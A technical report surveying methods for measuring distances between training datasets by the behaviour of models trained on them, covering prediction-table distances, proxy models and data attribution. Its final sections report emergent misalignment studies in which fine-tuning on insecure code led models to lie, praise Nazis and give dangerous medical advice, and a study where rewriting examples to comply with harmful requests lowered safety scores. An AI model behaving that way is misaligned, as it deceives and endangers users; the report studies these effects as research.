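In *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022) take this approach with image classifiers. They describe each network by a table of the probabilities it assigns, with one row per test image and one column per class. Since the table leaves out the weights, it can be used to compare any two networks that classify the same images using the same set of classes.

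The distance between two such tables, p and q, is the Bhattacharyya distance,

d(p, q) = −(1/N) Σ_n log Σ_c √(p_n(c) q_n(c)),

where n runs over the N images and c over the classes. The inner sum is 1 if both networks give identical probabilities for an image, and it shrinks as they diverge. For example, suppose three networks look at one picture of a cat and have to choose between "cat" and "dog".

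| Networks compared | Probabilities of "cat" | Inner sum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.11 |
| Second and third | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.894 | 0.11 |
| First and third | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

The distance between the first and third networks is greater than the other two distances combined, so this measure violates the triangle inequality. Ramesh and colleagues accept this because the alternatives that satisfy the inequality stop being informative when there are many images. The Hellinger distance, for instance, multiplies the inner sums together instead of averaging their logarithms. With 100 images like this one, 0.894¹⁰⁰ and 0.6¹⁰⁰ are both practically zero, so every pair of networks would seem to be at the maximum distance.

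### Matching training runs and labels

Ramesh and colleagues compared whole training runs as well as finished networks. Two runs can pass through the same predictions at different speeds, so comparing them after equal numbers of steps would show an unimportant difference. The researchers therefore measured time by progress, which ranges from 0 for a network that gives every class the same probability to 1 for one that gives every correct label a probability of 1.

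For a single image, the square roots of the probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1. The shortest path from ignorance to the truth is an arc on the sphere. A network's progress is how far along this path the point nearest to the network lies, as a fraction of the path's length, taking all images together. With one image and two classes, the arc is 45 degrees long. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 is 18.4 degrees from the end, so its progress is (45 − 18.4)/45, or 0.59. The distance between two runs is the average Bhattacharyya distance between networks with equal progress.

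Networks trained on different classes need one more step, since a network trained only on breeds of dog has no output for "truck". Ramesh and colleagues replace its last layer with a new one that covers all the classes. They run labelled pictures of each class through the rest of the network, average the resulting features, and use this average as the weights for that class. This method, called imprinting, takes no further training, and they found it almost as accurate as training a new last layer.

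However, imprinting brings back the problem with swapped labels, because it replaces the last layer, which encodes the swap, with one built from correct labels. Imprinted distances therefore measure differences in the features two networks learned, not in their original answers. If the datasets have the same set of labels, one can skip imprinting and compare the original outputs.

### Tasks from ImageNet

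The main experiment used six tasks made from ImageNet, with five random seeds each. After imprinting every network onto all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Ramesh and colleagues looked for a low-dimensional space where the distances between points matched the distances between networks. Three dimensions preserved 80% of the structure, even though the probability tables have more than ten million entries.

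The 2,430 points consisted of 1,830 snapshots from 30 training runs and 600 points along averaged runs, so the result, though striking, doesn't show that thousands of independently trained networks fell into three dimensions. Some of the simplicity must arise because neighbouring snapshots are naturally similar, and because all the runs start close to guessing and move towards the same correct labels.

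Training on one task also improved predictions on others that seemed unrelated. Networks trained only on the 118 classes of dogs made about 63% as much progress on the whole of ImageNet as networks trained on all of it. Networks trained on a random third of the classes made 92% as much. The variety of the classes seems to matter a lot, since a random selection includes animals, vehicles and household objects. But imprinting uses labelled pictures from every class, so these figures show that features learned from dogs are useful for other classes. This is closer to transferability than to similarity of behaviour. Ramesh and colleagues also point out that the runs eventually separate and the finished networks differ.

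To account for variation between seeds, they averaged the five runs for each task and measured the task's spread, which is the distance from this average to the most distant run. They then divided the distance between each pair of tasks by the mean of their spreads. If the result is less than 1, one can't reliably tell the tasks apart. Few of the studies discussed so far include such a check.

By this measure, the distances agreed with parts of WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning and supplies ImageNet's classes. Networks trained on instruments and on means of transport were closer to each other than to those trained on animals. Among the animals, dogs, reptiles and birds were closer to one another than to invertebrates. The training data did not include this tree, so the partial agreement is reassuring.

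Distances between datasets also depended on the kind of training. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, using labels made more difference for much of training than removing eight of the ten classes. Some networks learned without labels, by matching altered versions of the same picture. Of these networks, the ones that saw only two classes were closer to one that saw all ten than any network trained with labels was.

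The experiments took about 30,000 GPU-hours. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that repeating only the unlabelled training on ImageNet with five seeds would have cost about $60,000.

### Predictions from language models

A full table of predictions is harder to write out for a language model. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that a model predicting the next five words has about 10²⁰ possible outputs. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* avoids this problem by using only one log-probability per text.

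Kishino and colleagues, whose figures for seeds and fine-tuning appeared earlier, used the same method to compare other models. The median KL divergence was 0.95 bits per byte between randomly chosen models of the same type, such as two based on Llama 2, and 2.2 between randomly chosen models of any type. Rounding the weights of 50 popular models to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, produced a median divergence of 0.44 from the originals, slightly more than the 0.40 between base models and their fine-tuned versions. Anyone who compares two datasets this way should therefore store both models at the same precision, or the effect of rounding could easily be mistaken for an effect of the data.

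### The path from one task to another

Gao and Chaudhari proposed the coupled transfer distance in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*. They start with a network trained on the source dataset and gradually turn that dataset into the target while the network continues to train. The distance is the length of the path that the weights follow.

The method first uses optimal transport to pair source examples with target examples. It blends each pair, weighting the source image and label by 1 − τ and the target's by τ, and trains the network on these blends as τ rises from 0 to 1. Each small step in the weights adds √(2 KL) to the length of the network's path, where KL is the divergence between its predictions before and after the step. This is the distance that Fisher information gives, so a change in the weights that doesn't affect the predictions adds nothing. The method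 then pairs the examples again, this time to minimize these path lengths, and repeats the process until the distance settles, usually after four or five rounds.

The same idea works well for the least-squares lines through the origin from the start of this report. Blending any point of {(1, 2), (2, 4)} with (10, 20) gives another point on y = 2x, so the slope stays at 2 and the path has length zero. Turning {(1, 2), (2, 4)} into {(1, 2), (2, −4)} changes the slope from 2 to −1.2. Unlike OTDD or the energy statistic, this distance is smaller for the pair of datasets that give the same line.

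Gao and Chaudhari wanted to predict how hard it would be to fine-tune a neural network. Their measure of the distance between tasks depends on direction, as transfer does. The distance was 0.18 from MNIST to CIFAR-10 but only 0.06 the other way. Larger networks also had shorter paths between the same tasks, which fits the common observation that larger networks are easier to fine-tune.

The evidence that the coupled distance predicts the difficulty of fine-tuning is fairly weak. On five groups of classes from CIFAR-100, it had a correlation of 0.14 with the length of the path during ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.07 for Task2Vec and 0.02 for a Wasserstein distance between pixels. On this scale, the fine-tuning distances correlate only 0.36 with themselves, so 0.14 is better than it looks. But five tasks is a very small sample, and the p-value was 0.05.

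The method also takes a lot of computation, so Gao and Chaudhari paired examples only within blocks of up to 30 by 30 and used at most 19,200 examples from each dataset. The result measures how far one network has to move, which may differ from how far apart two networks end up if they train separately from random weights.

### How much the architecture matters

Comparing two datasets requires training on both with the same learning algorithm, but some parts of the algorithm matter more than others. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a single dataset, CIFAR-10, in 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, seed and how the pictures were altered. This produced about 150,000 snapshots and took about 60,000 GPU-hours.

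Three dimensions again preserved most of the structure, 76% on the training images and 63% on the test images. The runs differed most clearly by architecture, then by optimiser and batch size. The learning rate and most other settings made little difference. On the test images, networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes, even when their other settings differed.

If a convolutional network is trained on one dataset and a vision transformer on another, differences between the models may have little to do with the data. A small difference in learning rate matters less, at least for this kind of comparison.

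Two of their other findings could reduce the compute needed for the direct approach. They reconstructed most of the distances between networks from predictions on as few as 50 images, so the test set doesn't need to be large. They also found that a large network follows nearly the same path as a smaller one with a similar architecture, but makes more progress in the same number of steps.

### Controlling how much two datasets share

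ImageNet tasks differ in many ways at once. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) instead built pairs of datasets with a chosen amount of overlap. They trained a network on each dataset and compared the two networks' features using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similar each network's features are for every pair of test inputs, then compares these similarities between the two networks. A score of 1 means they agree perfectly.

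In the first set of experiments, both datasets covered the same classes or kinds of text, and the share of examples they had in common ranged from 0 to 100%. CKA generally rose with this share for image classifiers and small language models, and less consistently for a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures. This held both on test data similar to the training data and on unfamiliar data.

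A second set used the same pictures throughout and varied only the labels. Each picture contained a coloured shape and a digit. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each network learned two attributes, one of which they shared. For example, one might learn shape and digit while the other learned shape and colour. At the highest level, both learned all three attributes. CKA rose with the overlap between the tasks.

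The number of classes also grew, from 8 and 10 at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. More detailed labels may make networks more similar by forcing them to keep more information about each picture, so the shared task isn't the only possible explanation.

Li and colleagues also measured the mutual information between the degree of overlap and CKA. The mutual information was 0.36 for shared examples, 0.57 for shared tasks, and 0.75 when both increased together. These values come from different datasets and measure how consistent each relationship is, so they don't show that sharing a task has a larger effect than sharing examples.

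The trend also reversed in two cases. When the training sets drawn from CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet shared more classes, the networks' features became less similar on test images from the same dataset. Li and colleagues attribute this to the features being more spread out when the overlap is high. That explanation seems doubtful, because CKA ignores the overall scale of the features.

CKA also measures behaviour only indirectly. Like imprinted distances, it can miss swapped labels. It can also exaggerate a difference, because two networks with different features can still have identical outputs if a later layer undoes the difference.

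### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

Training a large language model on every candidate dataset is usually too expensive, so researchers often train small proxy models and assume that the data will affect the large model in the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this assumption with ten training datasets. Six of the datasets each came from a single collection, such as Wikipedia, books or scientific articles. Algorithms selected the text for the other four datasets, three to improve performance on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions, and one to worsen it.

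They trained a model with 760 million weights and several smaller proxy models on each dataset, then measured every model's loss on six test sets. If a proxy works well, the datasets that give it a low loss should also give the large model a low loss. The table shows R² for a straight line that predicts the large model's loss from the proxy's.

| Test set | Proxy with 175 times less compute | Proxy with 370 times less compute |
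|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD (reading questions) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

On the sixth test set, TriviaQA, R² was also 0.97 for the larger of these two proxies. Khaddaj and colleagues report that the smaller one did not track the large model well on two tests, TriviaQA and SQuAD.

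The small models were good proxies for the large model on most of the tests. On HellaSwag and COPA, some of them chose the right answer no more often than chance, but their losses still closely tracked the large model's. This is possible because the loss can fall as a model gives the right answer more probability, even if it still prefers a wrong one.

The high values may partly reflect how different the datasets were. At any size, a model trained on scientific articles will have a very different loss on web pages from one trained on web pages. Ten versions of the same web collection would be harder to rank. Khaddaj and colleagues trained only one model of each size on each dataset, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement on SQuAD comes from random seeds.

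An average loss can also hide differences between individual answers. On HellaSwag, the proxy tracked the large model closely for the great majority of questions, but on SQuAD agreement varied widely between questions. A separate experiment used image classifiers, with eight small and eight large networks trained on each of many altered versions of CIFAR-10. For four randomly chosen pictures, the small networks' average confidence in the right answer predicted that of the large networks with an R² of at least 0.97. Averaging over eight networks probably helped, because it removes much of the seed variation. Some of the alterations were also drastic, removing up to 75% of the training pictures from the test picture's own class.

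### The learning rate of the proxy

Proxies are less reliable when the datasets are similar. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 datasets, many of which were variations on one another. In one case, they trained models with 125 million weights on DCLM, a web collection, and on a version of it with more of the repetition removed. DCLM gave better results at one common learning rate, but at a slightly higher one the other version did, both in loss and in accuracy on five benchmarks.

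They explain this with a single training step of size η. The loss on the test data changes by approximately

−η a + ½ η² c,

where a measures how well the gradients of the training and test data agree, and c measures how sharply the test loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose that a is 1 and c is 10 for one dataset, while a is 0.8 and c is 4 for another. With η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0095 on the first and 0.0078 on the second, so the first looks better. With η = 0.1, it falls by 0.05 and 0.06, and the order reverses.

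This is consistent with the finding by Mao and colleagues that the learning rate has little effect, because even a small change can easily reverse the order of two nearly equal models. Mao and colleagues measured how far apart the training runs were, while Wang and colleagues asked which of two similar results was better.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a fair test should tune the large model's settings separately for each dataset, as companies do. Tuning then becomes part of the learning algorithm. They did this for a larger model, GPT2-Large, and compared its ranking of the 23 datasets with the ranking from proxies that used standard learning rates. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, and on some kinds of text within the Pile it was close to zero or negative.

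Their remedy is to train the proxy with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, so that the first term of the formula dominates. This raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three small models they tested. They needed more than 20,000 training runs to establish this, although the largest models had only about a billion weights.

The method is useful for choosing a dataset, but it makes the proxy less like the large model, because a network trained in such tiny steps learns much less than usual from its data. The proxy can show which dataset will probably give the lower loss, but it may not show how the large model will answer a particular question.

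## Data attribution as a way to compare datasets

Training a model on every dataset is impossible when there are too many of them. Even a pool of 20 examples has more than a million subsets that could serve as training sets. Data attribution estimates how a model's outputs would change if we added, removed or reweighted particular training examples. We can then predict the outputs for any subset by adding up the estimates for its examples, without training on it.

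### Fitting a linear function to many training runs

Ilyas and colleagues call this kind of predictor a datamodel. They choose a test image, train many networks on random subsets of a training set, and record each network's output for that image. They then fit a linear function,

predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 if it doesn't. The number θᵢ estimates how much example i raises or lowers the output. The function uses only the list of which examples are in the subset and ignores their content.

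The output in the experiments is the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a positive margin means the network classified the image correctly. The fit also penalises large values of θ, because a test image probably depends on only a small part of the training set. Datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty predicted new results more accurately than datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks without one.

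For the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. At 17 seconds each on one GPU, that is about 1,400 GPU-hours. The same networks were used to fit all 10,000 datamodels, one per test image. On new random halves, the predicted margins correlated above 0.99 with the true margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per half. Some of this correlation comes from differences between the test images, since an easy image has a large margin whichever half is used. But the linear relationship also held for individual images.

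The datamodels also predicted the effects of removals that weren't random. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images from the full training set, choosing them for their connection to a given test image. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in the margin was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images made networks misclassify the test image on average. The images to remove differ from one test image to the next, so removing one such set may leave most other answers unchanged.

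### Estimating the effects from gradients

Influence functions estimate the same effects from a single trained model. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. For a dataset of N examples, the estimated effect of removing example z on an output f is

(1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output and ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. The product H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/N estimates how far the weights would move if the model trained without z, and ∇f converts this movement into a change in the output.

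For example, a least-squares line through the origin, fitted to (1, 2), (2, 4) and five copies of (1, 0), has a slope of 1 because Σxy and Σx² are both 10. If the loss is half the squared error, each copy of (1, 0) has a gradient of 1, and the total curvature N·H is 10. The formula therefore predicts that removing one copy raises the slope by 1/10. Refitting without that copy gives a slope of 10/9, a rise of about 0.11.

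The formula assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that removing the example moves the weights only slightly. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. Training rarely runs until the weights settle, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Researchers can alter the Hessian to make the formula usable, but the result is then a less accurate estimate of the effect of removing an example.

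Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split this discrepancy into five parts. They found that the estimates matched retraining well for linear models but often poorly for neural networks. For networks, the estimates were closer to a different quantity, roughly how the model would change if one raised its loss on an example while keeping its weights and other predictions near their current values. This quantity can still help find mislabelled examples, but it doesn't show what a model trained on a different dataset would do.

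The Hessian's size is another difficulty, because it has a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. One common approximation, K-FAC, builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights, up from a previous record of 300 million. The influence rankings compared earlier with text similarity also rely on approximations like this.

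### A distance between two subsets

These estimates can also give a distance between datasets. The derivation below is original to this report, and none of the studies discussed here tests the distance directly.

Let T be a matrix with one row for each test output and one column for each training example, so that each entry is the effect of one example on one output. Let 1_S be the list of ones and zeros that describes a subset S. The predicted outputs for S are T1_S plus the constants θ₀. The constants are the same for every subset, so they cancel when we subtract the predictions for another subset S′. The length of what remains is

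D(S, S′) = ‖T(1_S − 1_S′)‖,

which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between predicted outputs.

Suppose there are four examples and two test outputs, and the rows of T are (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.2) and (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1).

| Subset | First output | Second output | Distance from {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {1, 4} | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

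Both {2, 3} and {1, 4} differ from {1, 3} by a single swap. Replacing example 1 with example 2 doesn't change the outputs, because the two examples have the same effects. Replacing example 3 with example 4 changes the outputs by 0.2 and 0.8, a Euclidean distance of √(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.82.

Datamodels predict outputs averaged over seeds, so D leaves out seed variation. If the behaviour distance B scores two outputs by their squared difference, and T is exactly right for m test outputs, then

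B(S, S′) − ½[B(S, S) + B(S′, S′)] = D² / m.

The left side is the behaviour distance minus the average seed variation of the two datasets. In the example, D²/m is 0.34 between {1, 3} and {1, 4}. A distance of zero means only that the average outputs are equal.

This distance can detect swapped labels, unlike OTDD or Task2Vec. If the pool contains the same picture twice, once labelled "cat" and once labelled "dog", each copy has its own column in T. The two copies' effects on the model's output for similar pictures should have opposite signs.

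Like the behaviour distance, D depends on which outputs we choose beforehand. If we add a third test output with effects (1, −1, 0, 0), the distance between {1, 3} and {2, 3} rises from 0 to 2. D can miss differences between datasets even when the test set is large. With 50,000 training examples and 10,000 test outputs, there are at least 40,000 independent ways to reweight the examples without changing any predicted output.

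Both datasets must also come from a shared pool. If one combined two separate datasets of 25,000 examples each and trained networks on random halves of the combined pool, nearly every half would contain between 12,300 and 12,700 examples from each dataset. The linear function would then have to predict the result of training on all 25,000 examples from one dataset and none from the other, which is far outside anything used to fit it. Influence functions are more flexible because they can estimate the effect of a new example from its gradient. However, they also assume that effects roughly add up, which is least likely when most of the data changes.

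### Comparing learning algorithms on the same data

*ModelDiff* keeps the dataset fixed and uses datamodels to compare two learning algorithms instead. This gives two versions of T, one per algorithm, with the same rows and columns. For each test input, the method scales its two rows to length 1 and subtracts from the first row its projection onto the second. If the rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 0.8), because only the first algorithm relies on training example 2.

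The method then finds combinations of training examples that account for much of the variation in these remainders, and collects the test inputs that those combinations affect most. A person guesses what feature these inputs share, then adds it to other images to see whether it affects the two kinds of model differently.

One comparison was between networks trained on photographs of animals with and without random cropping and flipping. Adding a spider web to random images raised the average confidence in "spider" by 15% for networks trained with cropping and flipping, and by 1% for those trained without. On CIFAR-10, adding a small pattern resembling windows raised confidence in "truck" by 7% for networks trained with a small learning rate and by 2% for those trained with a larger one.

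Two subsets that differ mainly in pictures of spider webs could therefore be far apart for one algorithm and close together for another. Anyone who changes the algorithm, even just its learning rate, also has to estimate T again.

### Differentiating through a whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute influence exactly instead of approximating it from the trained model. They multiply each example's loss by a weight wᵢ, which is normally 1. With the random seed fixed, any output of the final model is a function f of these weights. Their method works backwards through every training step to find how f changes with each weight, and then predicts

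f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1).

Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is minus the derivative with respect to that weight. The prediction is a straight-line approximation, even though the derivative is exact.

To test it, they removed random sets of examples, retrained with the same seed, and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, the average correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image network, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20% of it.

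These scores are so high partly because the seed is the same before and after the removal. To compare datasets, we need averages over many seeds. The effect of a single example can be tiny compared with the variation between seeds. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between predicted and actual outputs after removing single examples, because the outputs varied too much between runs. They found a clear correlation when they averaged over many seeds.

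Computing exact influence requires a separate backward pass for each test output, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and ten seeds, this equals 300,000 to 500,000 training runs, so fitting datamodels would probably take less computation. For a few outputs, exact influence takes much less computation than datamodels. The method also requires outputs to change smoothly with the weights, which many standard training procedures don't guarantee. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand can fix this, but the method then misses the effects of data used in those steps.

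In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of backward passes, each of which also needs a forward pass. One backward pass can measure any weighted combination of test outputs, so they choose a few informative combinations and estimate the whole matrix from them.

They offer two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to keep the total error in the matrix small, and SPELL to predict the changes in each output well. They tested both on ResNet-9 with all of CIFAR-10, and on a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The table shows the average rank correlation with retrained models for 500 test outputs.

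| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed | TinyStories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact influence | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

SPELL beat every other practical method with the same number of passes, but it was much less accurate than exact influence. MAGE with 100 passes had a lower correlation, 0.34 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data removed, even though the error in its matrix was only 16% of the matrix's size. A few test images with large effects account for most of the matrix's size, so most rows can be inaccurate without adding much to the total error. The distance D also depends mostly on outputs with large effects, so MAGE is probably better for estimating it.

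Other methods follow the course of training approximately. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) analyses their errors and develops a version for AdamW, a common optimiser, to correct the largest one. The remaining error depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of training steps, so long runs at high learning rates are still hard to approximate accurately.

### Replacing many examples at once

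Comparing two datasets usually means changing many examples together. In the least-squares example above, removing one copy of (1, 0) raises the slope by about 0.11, close to the estimate of 0.1. Removing all five copies raises the slope from 1 to 2, but the five estimates add up to only 0.5. Each removal leaves less data, so the next one changes the slope more.

Starting from the other dataset gives a different error. The line fitted to (1, 2) and (2, 4) has a slope of 2, and the influence formula predicts that each added copy of (1, 0) lowers it by 0.4. For five copies, the predicted drop is 2, but the actual drop is 1. The estimated gap between the two datasets is therefore 0.5 or 2, depending on which model one starts from.

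Influence estimates with large errors can still rank groups of training examples well. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that predicted and actual effects correlated well for many kinds of groups in real datasets, even when the predictions were far from the true values. They also showed mathematically that this correlation isn't guaranteed. A good correlation may be enough to find which of several groups matters most, but not to decide whether two datasets differ by more than seed variation.

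Similar examples are the hardest case. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term to the estimate for removing a group:

(1/N) ∇f · u + (1/2N²) u · H_f u,

where u is the sum of H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) over the group and H_f contains the second derivatives of f. The new term adds up a contribution from every pair of examples in the group. It is positive for two examples that move the model in similar directions, provided that f curves upwards.

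They compared the estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, choosing groups of similar examples. The ordinary sum had a rank correlation near zero in the harder cases. The correction improved the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. It wouldn't help with the five copies of (1, 0), because it accounts for how outputs respond to a change in the weights but keeps the original estimate of that change. The predictions of y = bx are linear in b, so the second term is zero and the estimated change in slope stays at 0.5.

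Heo and colleagues also used influence to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average score on seven tasks was 63.0 with random examples, 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence, and 66.9 with the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 19% with the highest-influence examples and 47% with random ones. In a smaller test with images, the highest-influence examples came from just a few classes, which suggests that choosing by individual influence often picks many examples that teach the same thing.

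*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) also includes the joint effects of pairs, triples and larger groups of examples. Storing an effect for every pair is impossible for a large dataset, so the method stores random combinations of the effects. It computes these by training with random weights on the examples and tracking higher derivatives.

Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as one likes if the effects of larger groups shrink fast enough, a condition called stability. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much computation and storage. The basic result applies to a fixed number of deletions, but it extends to any number under a stronger version of the condition. So far, the evidence that real training satisfies the condition comes from a few experiments with a minimal language model called microgpt. If the condition also holds for larger models, one could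 predict the effects of large changes to a dataset without assuming that the effects of separate changes add up.

### Tests on language models

Influence estimates are often poor predictors of how changing the training data affects a language model. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested them on several tasks and found that they performed consistently poorly in most settings.

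Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the predictions by retraining. They studied whether four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters decline to answer questions that have no known answer. For each model, they found the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to strengthen this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then retrained the model with each set either deleted or given double weight, keeping the training data in the same order.

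The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other changes in weight didn't produce a clear pattern either. This is a serious problem for the distance D, because it should predict the effects of deleting and reweighting examples.

Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced those responses with refusals, the models declined to answer more often, and when they replaced them with attempts to answer, the models declined less often. Both changes were larger than when they rewrote the responses in randomly chosen examples. So influence functions identified useful examples, even though they failed to predict the effect of removing them.

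The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. On one benchmark, the safety score was 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.78 after deleting either the examples that should most encourage refusal or those that should most discourage it. Rewriting the first set to refuse raised the score to 0.88, and rewriting the same set to comply lowered the score to 0.33. Rewriting random examples to comply lowered it to 0.35, so the choice of examples hardly mattered on this benchmark. It mattered more on HarmBench, where rewriting examples to comply gave scores of 0.42 for the influential examples and 0.63 for the random ones.

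Sindlinger and colleagues asked whether influential examples in pretraining data contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without all sentences that had a particular grammatical feature, such as reflexive pronouns. This let them check that the models learned the feature from those sentences, and test whether influence functions ranked the sentences highly for test pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They did the same for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

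The models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of text. On average, the examples with high influence were relevant, but they didn't always contain the feature or fact itself. The degree and kind of relevance varied with the feature, the size of the model and the approximation. This makes it risky to use a list of a model's most influential examples to infer what it learned. The estimates aren't necessarily wrong, though, because some examples that lack the feature or fact may provide indirect evidence for it.

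### Choosing data for pretraining

Even accurate attribution estimates may not show which data to use next. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argued in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026) that attribution is most useful for finding general properties of good training data. A ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it, but developers could test whether a property, such as a style of explanation, also helps with new data and other models.

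Removing a document, changing its weight slightly, and replacing a whole mixture of data are easy to confuse, but an accurate estimate of the effect of one may be wrong for the others. The value of a document also changes during training. A document the model learned from early on may be redundant later, and a harder one may become useful only once the model has learned the basics.

Matlin and colleagues illustrate their proposal with Coalson and colleagues' study of toxic language in Pythia-160M. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Coalson and colleagues then looked at individual tokens and found that common function words and isolated outliers had distorted the document scores. Penalising small clusters of the most influential tokens during training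 reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion weights.

The token scores from the 160-million-parameter model also worked for the larger models. But all of the models trained on the same text, so it isn't clear whether the approach would work on a different dataset. It also isn't clear whether a simple classifier for toxic tokens would do as well with less computation.

Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they say their position fails if rules derived from attribution can't select better data from a new collection than classifiers or perplexity can with the same total computation. That total includes the computation used to discover the rules.

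## Nearly identical datasets that produce different models

A dataset distance should at least get extreme cases right. Researchers have found fine-tuning datasets for language models that look almost the same but lead to very different behaviour, and others that change one model drastically and another hardly at all. These cases make good tests because the largest differences in behaviour are far greater than those caused by changing the random seed.

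### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

Betley and colleagues compared three datasets. In the insecure dataset, users ask for help with a programming task and the assistant writes code with security flaws without warning them. The secure dataset has the same requests but safe code. The educational dataset has the same insecure code, but the users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Only the insecure dataset made models broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the educational requests make a difference because they give the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code.

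Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the training with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers after training on the secure or educational data, with seven seeds for each dataset.

| Datasets | Requests | Code | Misalignment on ordinary questions |
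|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure and secure | Same | Different | Different |
| Insecure and educational | Different purpose | Same | Different |
| Secure and educational | Different purpose | Different | Nearly the same |

A measure that compares only the requests, such as the divergence from Ben-David and colleagues, gives a distance of zero between the insecure and secure datasets. A measure that compares only the answers gives zero between the insecure and educational datasets. OTDD has a similar fault because it ignores label names, even when they are what makes the models differ.

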